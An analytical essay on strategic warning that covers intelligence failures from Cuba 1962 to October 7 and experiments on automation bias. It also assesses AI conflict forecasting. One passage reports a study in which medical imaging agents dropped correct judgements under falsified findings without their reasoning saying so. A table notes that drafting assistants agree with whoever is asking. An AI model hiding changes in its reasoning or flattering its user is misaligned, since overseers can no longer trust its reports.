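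Without photographs, analysts relied on what the Soviets had done before. An estimate of September 19, whose conclusions survive in *Telegram 78480 from McCone, September 19*, acknowledged that missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage. But it judged that putting them there "would be incompatible with Soviet practice to date", and that a submarine base was more likely. McCone, who was away in France on his honeymoon, disagreed.

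Agents in Cuba were by then reporting the missiles. In *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, CIA historian Keeley (2022) writes that one agent saw a convoy carrying them on September 12, but his report didn't reach analysts until September 21. By October 1, analysts had a second agent's report that supported the first. Another agent gave the coordinates of secret work near San Cristóbal. On October 14, a U-2 took 928 photographs of the area in six minutes, and the next day analysts identified medium-range missiles in them.

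Keeley concludes that human sources discovered the missiles in Cuba and the U-2 only confirmed them. The agents certainly helped show where to look, but critics count about 3,500 inaccurate missile reports from CIA agents in 1961 and 1962. Keeley answers that many of these were accurate sightings of shorter-range weapons, and that nobody could have seen a long-range missile before September because none had arrived. That is fair to the agents, but it didn't help analysts decide whether the next report described a long-range missile.

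Holland is also less impressed by how officials used the agents' reports. The CIA officers who had matched the reports feared the White House would distrust anything from the CIA, so they persuaded the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own agency, to request the flight. He says nobody at the October 9 meeting argued single-mindedly for lifting the restrictions so that a U-2 could photograph the suspected site. The attendees recommended one short flight over western Cuba. After the photographs came back, President Kennedy removed all limits on U-2 flights.

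Raymond Garthoff, a historian of the Cuban missile crisis, thinks that finding the missiles a week or two sooner would have made no difference. Holland replies that finding them a week to ten days later would have made one, because some would by then have been ready to fire. Whoever is right, Cuba is a strong case against having fewer sensors, because officials restricted one that worked and the United States found the missiles almost four weeks later than it might have.

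### Ukraine, 2021–22

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States publicly predicted the invasion. A former DIA officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, calls the warning a success by any fair measure. American agencies identified that Russia was likely to invade, and when and how it might do so, and the CIA's director flew to Moscow to deliver the warning in person.

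Satellites could show troops gathering on Ukraine's borders, but governments that knew about the build-up still disagreed about what it meant. France and Germany were among the allies that doubted Russia would attack. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much. They were right about the cost, but Russia invaded anyway. American officials correctly predicted the invasion, but they could learn little from counting tanks about how well either army would fight, and many expected Kyiv to fall within days.

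The United States foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so a state that invests enormously in technical collection can foresee an attack. How much the technology contributed is unclear, because the United States hasn't published how much of its intelligence came from satellites, intercepts or agents.

The warning also had limited effect. The Cipher Brief article criticizes governments for imposing the most important sanctions and greatly increasing military aid only after Russian forces had crossed the border. Its author, who led a company's intelligence team at the time, says his team predicted the start of the war to within a day and the company moved its people in advance. Moving staff is much cheaper than imposing sanctions on a major economy, so the difference in response probably reflects the cost of acting as much as the quality of the decision-makers.

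### Hezbollah and Hamas

In September 2024, less than a year after Hamas surprised it, Israel detonated booby-trapped pagers and hand-held radios carried by Hezbollah members in Lebanon, then killed much of the group's leadership in air strikes. CTC Sentinel treats these operations as evidence that Israel had prepared extensively for a war with Hezbollah. Israel used largely the same intelligence services and similar tools against both groups, although the Mossad works abroad and the Shin Bet ran the agents in Gaza.

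The army's inquiry suggests that priorities account for much of the difference. All Israel News' *Oct 7 failure investigations* reports that even before 2014, Israel's military and political leaders ranked Iran and Hezbollah as the main threats and gave them most of the resources. This was reasonable, since Hezbollah was much stronger than Hamas. Miri Eisin, a retired Israeli intelligence officer, told CTC Sentinel that many Israelis had expected an attack much like October 7, but from Hezbollah in the north.

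The priorities were older than the 2021 Gaza barrier, so the barrier can't have created them, though it may have made them easier to keep. All Israel News says that the fence gave the army a false sense of security and led to a fatal reduction in troops along the border, particularly at weekends. That would be the best evidence yet that technology led the army to thin out the defence, but the article doesn't quote the inquiry on this point.

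The comparison is also weak because sabotaging an enemy's equipment and finding its leaders are different from foreseeing its attack. Israel knew a great deal about Hamas's tunnels and weapons too, but the attack still surprised it. Hezbollah never attempted a surprise invasion, so nobody knows whether Israel's better coverage of Lebanon would have detected one.

### When the spy is wrong

Human sources can fail as badly as sensors. An Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, defected and told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that the DIA circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Largely because of him, an American estimate of October 2002 said that Iraq "has" biological weapons, whereas earlier estimates had said that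 it could have them.

Curveball had made up his account of mobile weapons laboratories. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no evidence of them and concluded that two suspicious trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

The commission that investigated the affair found that the DIA's human intelligence service hadn't tried to vet Curveball, because it saw itself as a conduit for Germany's reports. One warning came in May 2000, when an American who met him noticed that he seemed to have a hangover and spoke English very well, although the Germans had told the Americans he spoke none. Another came in April 2002, when a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator, but that it still believed much of what he said.

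Satellite images also contradicted him, showing a wall across the path that he said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts set the images aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive American intelligence. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, so the idea wasn't absurd, but it allowed analysts to dismiss any photograph that contradicted their source.

Three other human sources seemed to confirm the story, but having several sources was no protection because nobody checked them properly. By 2002, the CIA and a foreign service had concluded that one was a fabricator. The DIA had issued a notice saying so but never recalled his report, and the October estimate used it. Another source took back his claim in 2003.

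Curveball led the United States to see a threat that didn't exist, whereas the victim of a surprise attack misses a real one. But a spy whom analysts want to believe could just as easily tell them that an enemy is peaceful.

### Recruiting inside a closed group

Spies are hard to recruit in closed groups, whose members deal mainly with people they already trust. World Politics Review's *U.S. Intelligence After the War on Terror* explains that American officers couldn't find potential sources on al-Qaeda in the places where they usually met people overseas. A Soviet diplomat might go to an embassy reception, where an American could get to know him over several months, but a bin Laden follower in Afghanistan wouldn't. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert, told the 9/11 Commission that penetrating even a small terrorist group can take years. The risks also deter recruits. Hamas, for example, repeatedly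 arrested and tried people it accused of collaborating with Israel.

A group that catches an informer may keep him working and control what he reports. It can have him pass on accurate but unimportant facts until his handlers trust him, then use him to deliver a lie when it matters most. Other sources work against their handlers from the start. In December 2009, Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor whom American and Jordanian officers believed they had placed inside al-Qaeda, blew himself up at a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan. He killed seven Americans working for the CIA, who had been so eager to meet him that nobody searched him at the gate.

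An honest, well-placed source doesn't guarantee good warning either. Israel's leaders waited too long to hear from Marwan in 1973, and Shin Bet managers set aside a credible source in Gaza in 2023.

In a 2014 article in *Intelligence and National Security*, the American terrorism scholar Daniel Byman argued against putting too much weight on spies. CTC Sentinel summarises the article as a warning that overemphasising human intelligence risks ignoring the equally critical role of signals intelligence. There are good reasons to agree. A wiretap doesn't require anyone to betray their friends, and it can help test whether an agent is telling the truth. Before September 11, intercepts provided the first lead on two of the hijackers. But intercepts reveal little about people who stay off the phone.

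*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, predicts that AI will produce far more disinformation. It argues that this will make it more important to have human sources whom officers have tested over time and who can corroborate technical collection. The Curveball case shows that human sources also have to be checked against technical collection.

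### What stopped the plots that failed

Erik Dahl used press reports, government statements and court records to collect 176 failed terrorist plots and attacks against Americans between 1987 and October 2010, excluding those in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 15 cases the attackers tried and failed, in nine they gave up, and in 24 the reason for failure was unclear. Police, intelligence agencies or other outsiders stopped the remaining 128.

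Dahl coded what had helped to stop each of the 128, and a plot could count under more than one heading.

| What helped stop the plot | Plots in the US (89) | Plots overseas (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence | 66 | 14 |
| Signals intelligence | 11 | 6 |
| Intelligence or operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Chance encounter with police | 8 | 1 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
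| Plotters' own public threats | 5 | none |

Human intelligence helped stop 74% of the domestic plots, and signals intelligence helped stop 12%. But Dahl's category of human intelligence consists of informants, undercover officers and tips from the public, and has little to do with secret agents abroad. In the Fort Dix case, men planning to attack an army base in New Jersey took a video of their weapons training to an electronics shop to have it copied, and an employee called the police. The FBI placed two informants in the group, watched it for 15 months and arrested the men in May 2007, when two of them tried to buy machine guns.

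Those methods depend on a population that will call the police and on officers who can move around freely, and Israel had neither in Gaza. Most of the plots were also small. *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security* (Dahl, 2021) counts 230 unsuccessful plots in the United States since September 11, only 28 of them directed by foreign terrorist groups. The overseas plots in the 2011 data are closer to the cases that matter for strategic surprise, and the largest category for them is intelligence or operations abroad. That category includes tips from allies, so the data don't show whether the allies learned of a plot from a spy or a wiretap.

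Dahl acknowledges that he looked only at failed plots, so he can't tell whether informants were just as common in plots that succeeded. Studies of Pearl Harbor and October 7 have the reverse bias, because they look only at attacks that succeeded. Defence lawyers have also accused informants of drawing suspects into crimes. If that happened, some of the plots that informants exposed might never have become serious without them.

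*Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), a brief from START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, covers successful plots as well as foiled ones. Martha Crenshaw, Dahl and Margaret Wilson examined 121 jihadist plots between 1993 and 2017, of which 82% were wholly or partly foiled. Surveillance was the main means in 36.2% of the foiled plots and informants in 28.7%. Informants and tips from the community and families together account for about 46%, well below Dahl's 74%.

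The two figures aren't directly comparable, because START gave each plot one main cause and Dahl allowed several. The brief also doesn't say how much of the surveillance was electronic, or whether the authorities had surveillance or informants in the plots that succeeded. The attackers it classed as lone wolves or possible lone wolves were the hardest to stop, and 63.2% of them had some success. Informants and wiretaps reveal little about a person who confides in nobody.

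The same agencies can also do much better without changing their tools. Dahl's Belfer Center brief notes that the FBI and its partners failed to prevent the bombing of the World Trade Center in February 1993, then within months stopped a plot to bomb the United Nations headquarters and two New York tunnels. The agencies had an informant among the plotters. Dahl thinks the first attack made the difference because it pushed investigators to look for similar groups and their superiors to listen. Similarly, in the Israeli comparison, intelligence was best on the target that worried leaders most.

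### Which mix does the evidence favour?

None of these studies measures a state's mix of spies and sensors against how often it is surprised. *American jihadi terrorism* (2016) notes that few studies had even made direct quantitative comparisons of successful and unsuccessful jihadist plots in the United States, and its own comparison covers offenders, incidents and targets. Measuring the mix would require access to secret budgets and a count of the attacks that good warning prevented, so any recommendation is based on a few cases.

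Those cases give little support to having fewer sensors. American officials kept the U-2 away from western Cuba in 1962, Zeira left the listening devices in Egypt off for most of the week before the 1973 war, and Unit 8200 cut its coverage of Gaza from 2021. The Israeli equipment might not have detected the attacks, but turning it off didn't make anyone more alert, and in 1973 Israel's leaders didn't know it was off.

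The case for more human sources is stronger than the case for fewer sensors, especially against small groups at home and where a state already has plenty of technical collection. Spies and sensors tend to have different weaknesses. In Cuba, agents could say where to look, but few officials would act on their word. Aerial photographs could settle the matter once the camera was pointed at the right place. In the Curveball case, satellite images should have made analysts doubt the human source.

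In 2023, adding informers and Arabic speakers for Gaza would have competed for money and people with Israel's work on Iran and Hezbollah. Unless Israel's leaders had worried more about Hamas, a larger budget for spies would probably have gone to Lebanon too.

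## Do people stop checking when a machine is watching?

The public record can't show whether Israeli officers deferred to their software before October 7, so evidence on deference has to come mainly from experiments. Researchers give people an automated aid, make it fail at chosen moments, and count how often the people err too.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied cockpit automation with NASA in the 1990s, sorted these failures into two kinds. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine flagged nothing, although other instruments showed a problem. For example, a pilot might overlook a gauge in the red because no alert sounded. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it, such as shutting down a healthy engine because of a false alert.

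Omission errors matter more for warning than commission errors. An attacker who knows roughly what the defender's system detects will try to give it nothing to flag. If that works, the defender depends on people who are still looking without a prompt. A commission error would more often mean calling up reservists against an attack that isn't coming, which is expensive but usually less dangerous than being surprised. But a commission error can also have the same result as an omission error, for example if software labels a massing army as an exercise and an officer accepts the label.

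### The cockpit experiments

In *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA, Skitka tested whether people miss more with a machine's help than without it. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half also had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the monitor missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six more.

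The students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, while those without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, so the events were easy to see for anyone looking. The students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 events out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it, because the monitor's correct announcements helped them with the rest.

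Whether the monitor was worth having therefore depends on how much a missed event matters. If each of the six unannounced events had counted a little more than three times as much as the others, the students would have done just as well without the monitor. In strategic warning, one missed attack can outweigh years of correct routine reports.

The students underestimated the monitor, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. People can evidently stop checking a machine's work without overrating the machine. Students who said that the monitor let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer. These are only correlations, and some students may have rated it poorly because they had been checking and had caught its mistakes.

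In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka had some people work in pairs. Both members were responsible for monitoring, though the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do. The pairs did not make significantly fewer omission errors than people working alone. Teaching participants about the two kinds of error cut commission errors from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but made no difference to omission errors. A companion study at NASA found the same bias in two-person crews of real pilots, although it had no solo pilots for comparison.

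Experience does not reliably prevent these errors either. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios where both errors were possible, and found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors.

### Reliable machines and the cost of checking

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the existing experiments and concluded that automation complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On that account, an analyst with a single task would be fairly safe from complacency.

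A later review, Lyell and Coiera's *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), found automation bias even in people doing only one task, typically a diagnosis in which the machine's answer was complicated to check. Intelligence analysis is closer to diagnosis than to flying a simulator. They also warn that few of the studies reported whether the effect was statistically significant compared with a control group.

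The same review found that people made significantly more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Seeing a machine fail now and then regularly reminds users to check it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch a generally reliable system's errors when they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift.

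A better warning system will therefore miss fewer things, but fewer people will be looking for the ones it does miss. Which effect is larger depends on the system, and Skitka's students did better overall with theirs. A presentation published by NASA states as a general rule that the more a system automates, the more it helps when it works and the more trouble it causes when it fails.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which correct software alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. When the software was wrong, omission errors rose by between 24.5% and 33.3%, depending on the condition, and commission errors ran at between 52% and 66%. Interrupting the participants or making the task more complex had no effect. Measurements of how people read in this kind of task suggest that they make these errors because they check less. Fewer of them opened the relevant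 reference material when the software was wrong than when they had no software, and those who spent less time on it made more errors of both kinds.

Specialists stop checking too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

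*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some evidence that experiments exaggerate automation bias. It lists nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no knowledge of the subject, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and no stake in it. When experts did their own kind of work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. The mammogram experiment is a large exception, perhaps because radiologists can't quickly check whether a suggested rating is right. Intelligence analysts often can't quickly check a machine's suggestions either.

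The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a simple data-labelling task with suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. A listener who doubts a software translation of a phone call has to find the recording and someone who speaks the dialect, which is much more work than accepting the text.

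Language models haven't removed the problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians relied too heavily on a state-of-the-art language model, even when it was wrong. AI agents also make commission errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recorded each agent's own judgement of a medical image and then gave it a false finding. Agents abandoned correct judgements, and those less accurate on their own did so more often. Their written reasoning didn't mention the change, so a person checking it wouldn't have learned that the agent had been right at first.

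### Friend or enemy?

Few experiments use military tasks. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they received advice after answering and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described in the instructions as either extensively tested or still being tested.

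Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, those with the least background in AI changed their answer 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. In their explanation, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and those with a lot know when to question it.

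The curve shows who takes advice more often, but not who takes too much, because some of the advice was right and some of the changes were improvements. Participants had also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They also analysed separately the easier rounds, in which participants could confirm the right answer from a guide, so following wrong advice was clearly a mistake.

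| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed answer when adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where the advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

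The first three rows show how often participants' final answers differed from their first ones. The paper's summary tables give higher figures for a measure with the same definition, 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public. Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the public did.

The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, but the public hardly did. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about the uses of AI but less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

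The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They started out better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public. But the gap in errors remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background. They credit West Point's training but acknowledge that they can't prove it. AI background did not predict errors in the adjusted analysis, which counts against AI knowledge as the explanation. The cadets may have tried harder because the test was about their future profession. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and the public had answered three years earlier.

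The experiment also has two limits as evidence about warning. It couldn't detect omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. And everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which reduces overreliance, according to studies cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). A system that shows its verdict before the analyst has formed one would probably mislead both groups more often.

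### Rejecting a machine that is right

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct automated advice, which is called algorithm aversion. The standard military example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

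In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn blame failures in the system that tracked aircraft and told friends from enemies, combined with an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces the two disasters to the organisations that ran the weapons. The US Army operated Patriot with a bias towards the system, and the US Navy operated Aegis with a bias towards the human, so doctrine and training made a particular kind of mistake more likely in each service. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two weapons, and both cases are famous because something went wrong. They don't show how often each service's approach prevented an accident.

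Distrust can also be correct. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Like the crew of the Vincennes, he overruled his machine, but he was right. Horowitz, who tells Petrov's story in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that trust tends to swing. Users expect too much of a new technology and stop looking for its errors. Later there can be a "trust gap", when the technology has become better than people believe.

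Kahn and colleagues also tried to measure aversion in the aircraft experiment. They counted the rounds in which participants got correct AI advice and did not switch to it, and found 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. They concluded that people were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. This is doubtful, because the percentages appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was wrong. If the advice was right in about half of those rounds, then roughly nine out of ten people who got good advice kept their first answer. Many of them must have been right already and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

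Algorithm aversion matters for warning mainly because of false alarms, which *Trusting the Tool* notes often lead people to stop using a system. Since attacks are rare, officers who learn from experience will tend to ignore a warning system's alarms but trust it when it gives none. Omission errors and algorithm aversion both lead to inaction at a border, though they look like opposites in a laboratory. No experiment has tested the combination on a warning system. Medicine offers a hint of it, since automated verdicts reportedly influence people most when the case is classified as normal. People tend to blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, so an officer who trusted a quiet system may expect an easier inquiry than one who mobilised for nothing.

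### From seconds to months

Participants in the aircraft experiment had a few seconds to judge whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. An analyst watching an enemy army works for months on evidence that fits several explanations. If he decides that no attack is coming, he may not find out for a year whether he was right, and most analysts go their whole careers without seeing an attack.

People in warning centres probably also check less when a machine is watching. Students flying simulators and people writing prescriptions did so, and conditions in a warning centre should strengthen the tendency. The automated monitor in Skitka's study missed or misreported 12 events in a little over an hour, yet people still relied on it. A warning system might run for years without a visible failure, and according to the International AI Safety Report, people's early experience with a system strongly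 shapes how they use it later.

Driving is a closer comparison than identifying aircraft, because drivers using automation also spend long, uneventful periods waiting for a rare failure. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that American regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. That count doesn't measure how many crashes the software prevented.

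The exact error rates almost certainly don't carry over to intelligence analysis. Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than attacks are, and the participants had nothing at stake. Analysts also have time to think, which might protect them, although *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the evidence on time pressure as inconclusive. People don't always use the time they have to check. Britain's Post Office kept trusting a faulty accounting system even as it appeared to show that hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, were stealing. This led to 736 wrongful prosecutions.

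The cadets' good judgment may not transfer to warning systems either. They gave more weight to an adviser described as extensively tested, which is reasonable if the description is informative. For a warning system, "extensively tested" would usually refer to exercises or simulations, because real attacks are too rare to test against.

Participants also had no opinion about an aircraft before they saw it, whereas Israeli officers in 1973 and 2023 had firm beliefs about the enemy before the last warnings arrived. An officer like that might welcome a machine's reassurance and dismiss its alarm, or he might trust the machine over a sergeant and change his mind. The experiments don't show which he would do, but they suggest he would be less likely to question a reassuring output if doing so took work.

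Finally, the experiments leave the people in place, while organisations often introduce automation to reduce staff. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, needed only 20 people to match a unit from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. A warning unit that made similar cuts would lose most of the people who might notice what the software missed.

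## Can AI give warning of an attack, and does it add new ways to be surprised?

Intelligence agencies use AI, or are testing it, for five kinds of warning work. Each has a typical error.

| Task | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting change in imagery | Pictures of the same place at different times | Flags on new vehicles, digging or buildings | Flags harmless changes; misses what camouflage hides |
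| Transcribing and translating | Recorded calls, radio traffic, foreign-language text | Searchable text in the analyst's language | Gets slang, code words and muffled speech wrong |
| Linking records | Names, phone numbers, travel and visa data | Records that probably concern the same person | Merges two people, or splits one person with two spellings |
| Forecasting conflict | Past violence, economic and political data, news | A probability of war or an expected number of deaths | Repeats the recent past |
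| Drafting assessments | Reports and an analyst's question | A written summary or judgement | Makes unsupported claims; agrees with the person asking |

Better tools for analyzing images, translating and linking records would have helped before some earlier surprises. Software that compared each new picture with older ones could have flagged India's preparations hours before the nuclear test of May 11, 1998. Machine translation could have given the NSA a rough version of the September 10, 2001, intercepts within minutes. A program that searched the agency's records for every suspicious first name might have found Nawaf al-Hazmi's surname more than a year and a half before he helped hijack a plane.

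But activity at India's test site had started and stopped for years, so the software would also have raised many false alarms. The translated intercepts would still not have included a target.

Forecasts and drafted assessments are harder to check than flagged photographs. An analyst who doubts a flag can look at the photograph, but has no original to compare with a forecast of a 4% chance of war next month.

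### Continuing wars and new ones

Researchers who forecast armed conflict often compare their models with the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), an open-source system that predicts deaths by country and by map square. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) shows its forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. ViEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares exceeded that number, and the forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. The paper promotes a rival model, which predicted eight squares, and one border over six months is too little evidence to judge either model.

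Assuming that existing violence will continue is a sensible way to forecast where most people will die. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts deaths from August 2024 to July 2025, and the highest totals were in Ukraine (57,166), Israel and the Palestinian territories (17,427), the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, Russia and Mexico. All six had serious violence before August 2024. A forecaster who made this assumption would have identified these places, but would have had no warning of new wars.

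Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also use news that doesn't fit into a table of numbers. In one set-up in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), a model receives data and a news summary for the past three months, then predicts the next month's deaths and whether violence will escalate, ease, continue or stay absent.

### Have language models caught up with human forecasters?

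Testers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, did not significantly beat a forecaster who always said 50%. Leading models then scored about 0.122 on ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test on which lower scores are better. The general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.096.

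By July 2026 the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. It says language models haven't matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though it calls this a small sample. It also says professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus have beaten the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest.

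Newer results have made that last point out of date. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot in the summer.

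The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions. He took this back in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He now works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the matter, but his explanation is plausible. He says a model can do a week of his research in half an hour, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, so it can base its forecast on far more past cases. He still calls the forecasting tournaments closer to exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests.

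None of these overall scores shows how well AI foresees the start of a war. According to Metaculus, bots in the spring 2026 contest made forecasts on 297 scored questions about events due within months. If three questions in a test of that size concerned wars that did break out, and a bot gave each war a 2% chance, those three misses would add less than 0.01 to its average Brier score. A forecaster could therefore top the rankings without giving any useful warning of war.

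### A test on the eve of war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, after the leading models had finished training, so they couldn't have memorised the outcome. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, gave five language models only the news published before each of 11 moments between February 27 and March 6, and asked them 42 questions with checkable answers.

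On the eve of the strikes, most of the models assessed that the crisis was heading towards open conflict, on the grounds that the United States had sent too large a force to withdraw without a major concession. Li and colleagues also asked how likely Washington was to put sanctions or diplomacy first. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave that a fairly high probability too, because mediators were reporting progress at talks in Geneva, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a much lower one. If the talks had been a deliberate cover for the attack, they would have partly misled GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash.

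Li and colleagues scored each model as one minus the average gap between its probabilities and the outcomes, so always answering 50% scores 0.5. The average was 0.72 overall and 0.71 on the eve of the attack. The models did best on economic effects such as gas prices (0.79) and worse on political signals and the spread of the war (both 0.67). The average was 0.55 on the three questions about March 3, which covered new countries joining the war, ground operations and Iranian help for Hezbollah. That is barely better than always answering 50%.

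Even the 0.71 is weak evidence about strategic surprise. It rests on three questions, which Li and colleagues wrote after the war had begun. Asking whether the United States is likely to strike Iran already directs the model to the right danger, and identifying that danger is much of an analyst's job. The American build-up was also public, whereas Hamas and Egypt disguised theirs.

### The case for AI

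*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) makes a careful case for AI. It was written for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. After reviewing recent research and interviewing officials, academics and companies in both countries, the researchers concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises. Tournament results since then don't settle whether that has changed, because they don't measure the start of wars separately.

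They see two promising uses for AI. It could track signs of rising risk across far more data than people can read, and it could work out the possible consequences of a shock immediately after it happens. Both uses would help most in countries that intelligence agencies seldom watch.

How far ahead a model can usefully forecast depends on what it predicts. Scores for a country's general instability may extend years ahead, but policymakers already know, for example, that Niger is less stable than Denmark. Forecasts of an expected event, such as an election, work over months. Predictions of where something will happen, such as where troops will move next, work over days or weeks and usually cover one small region.

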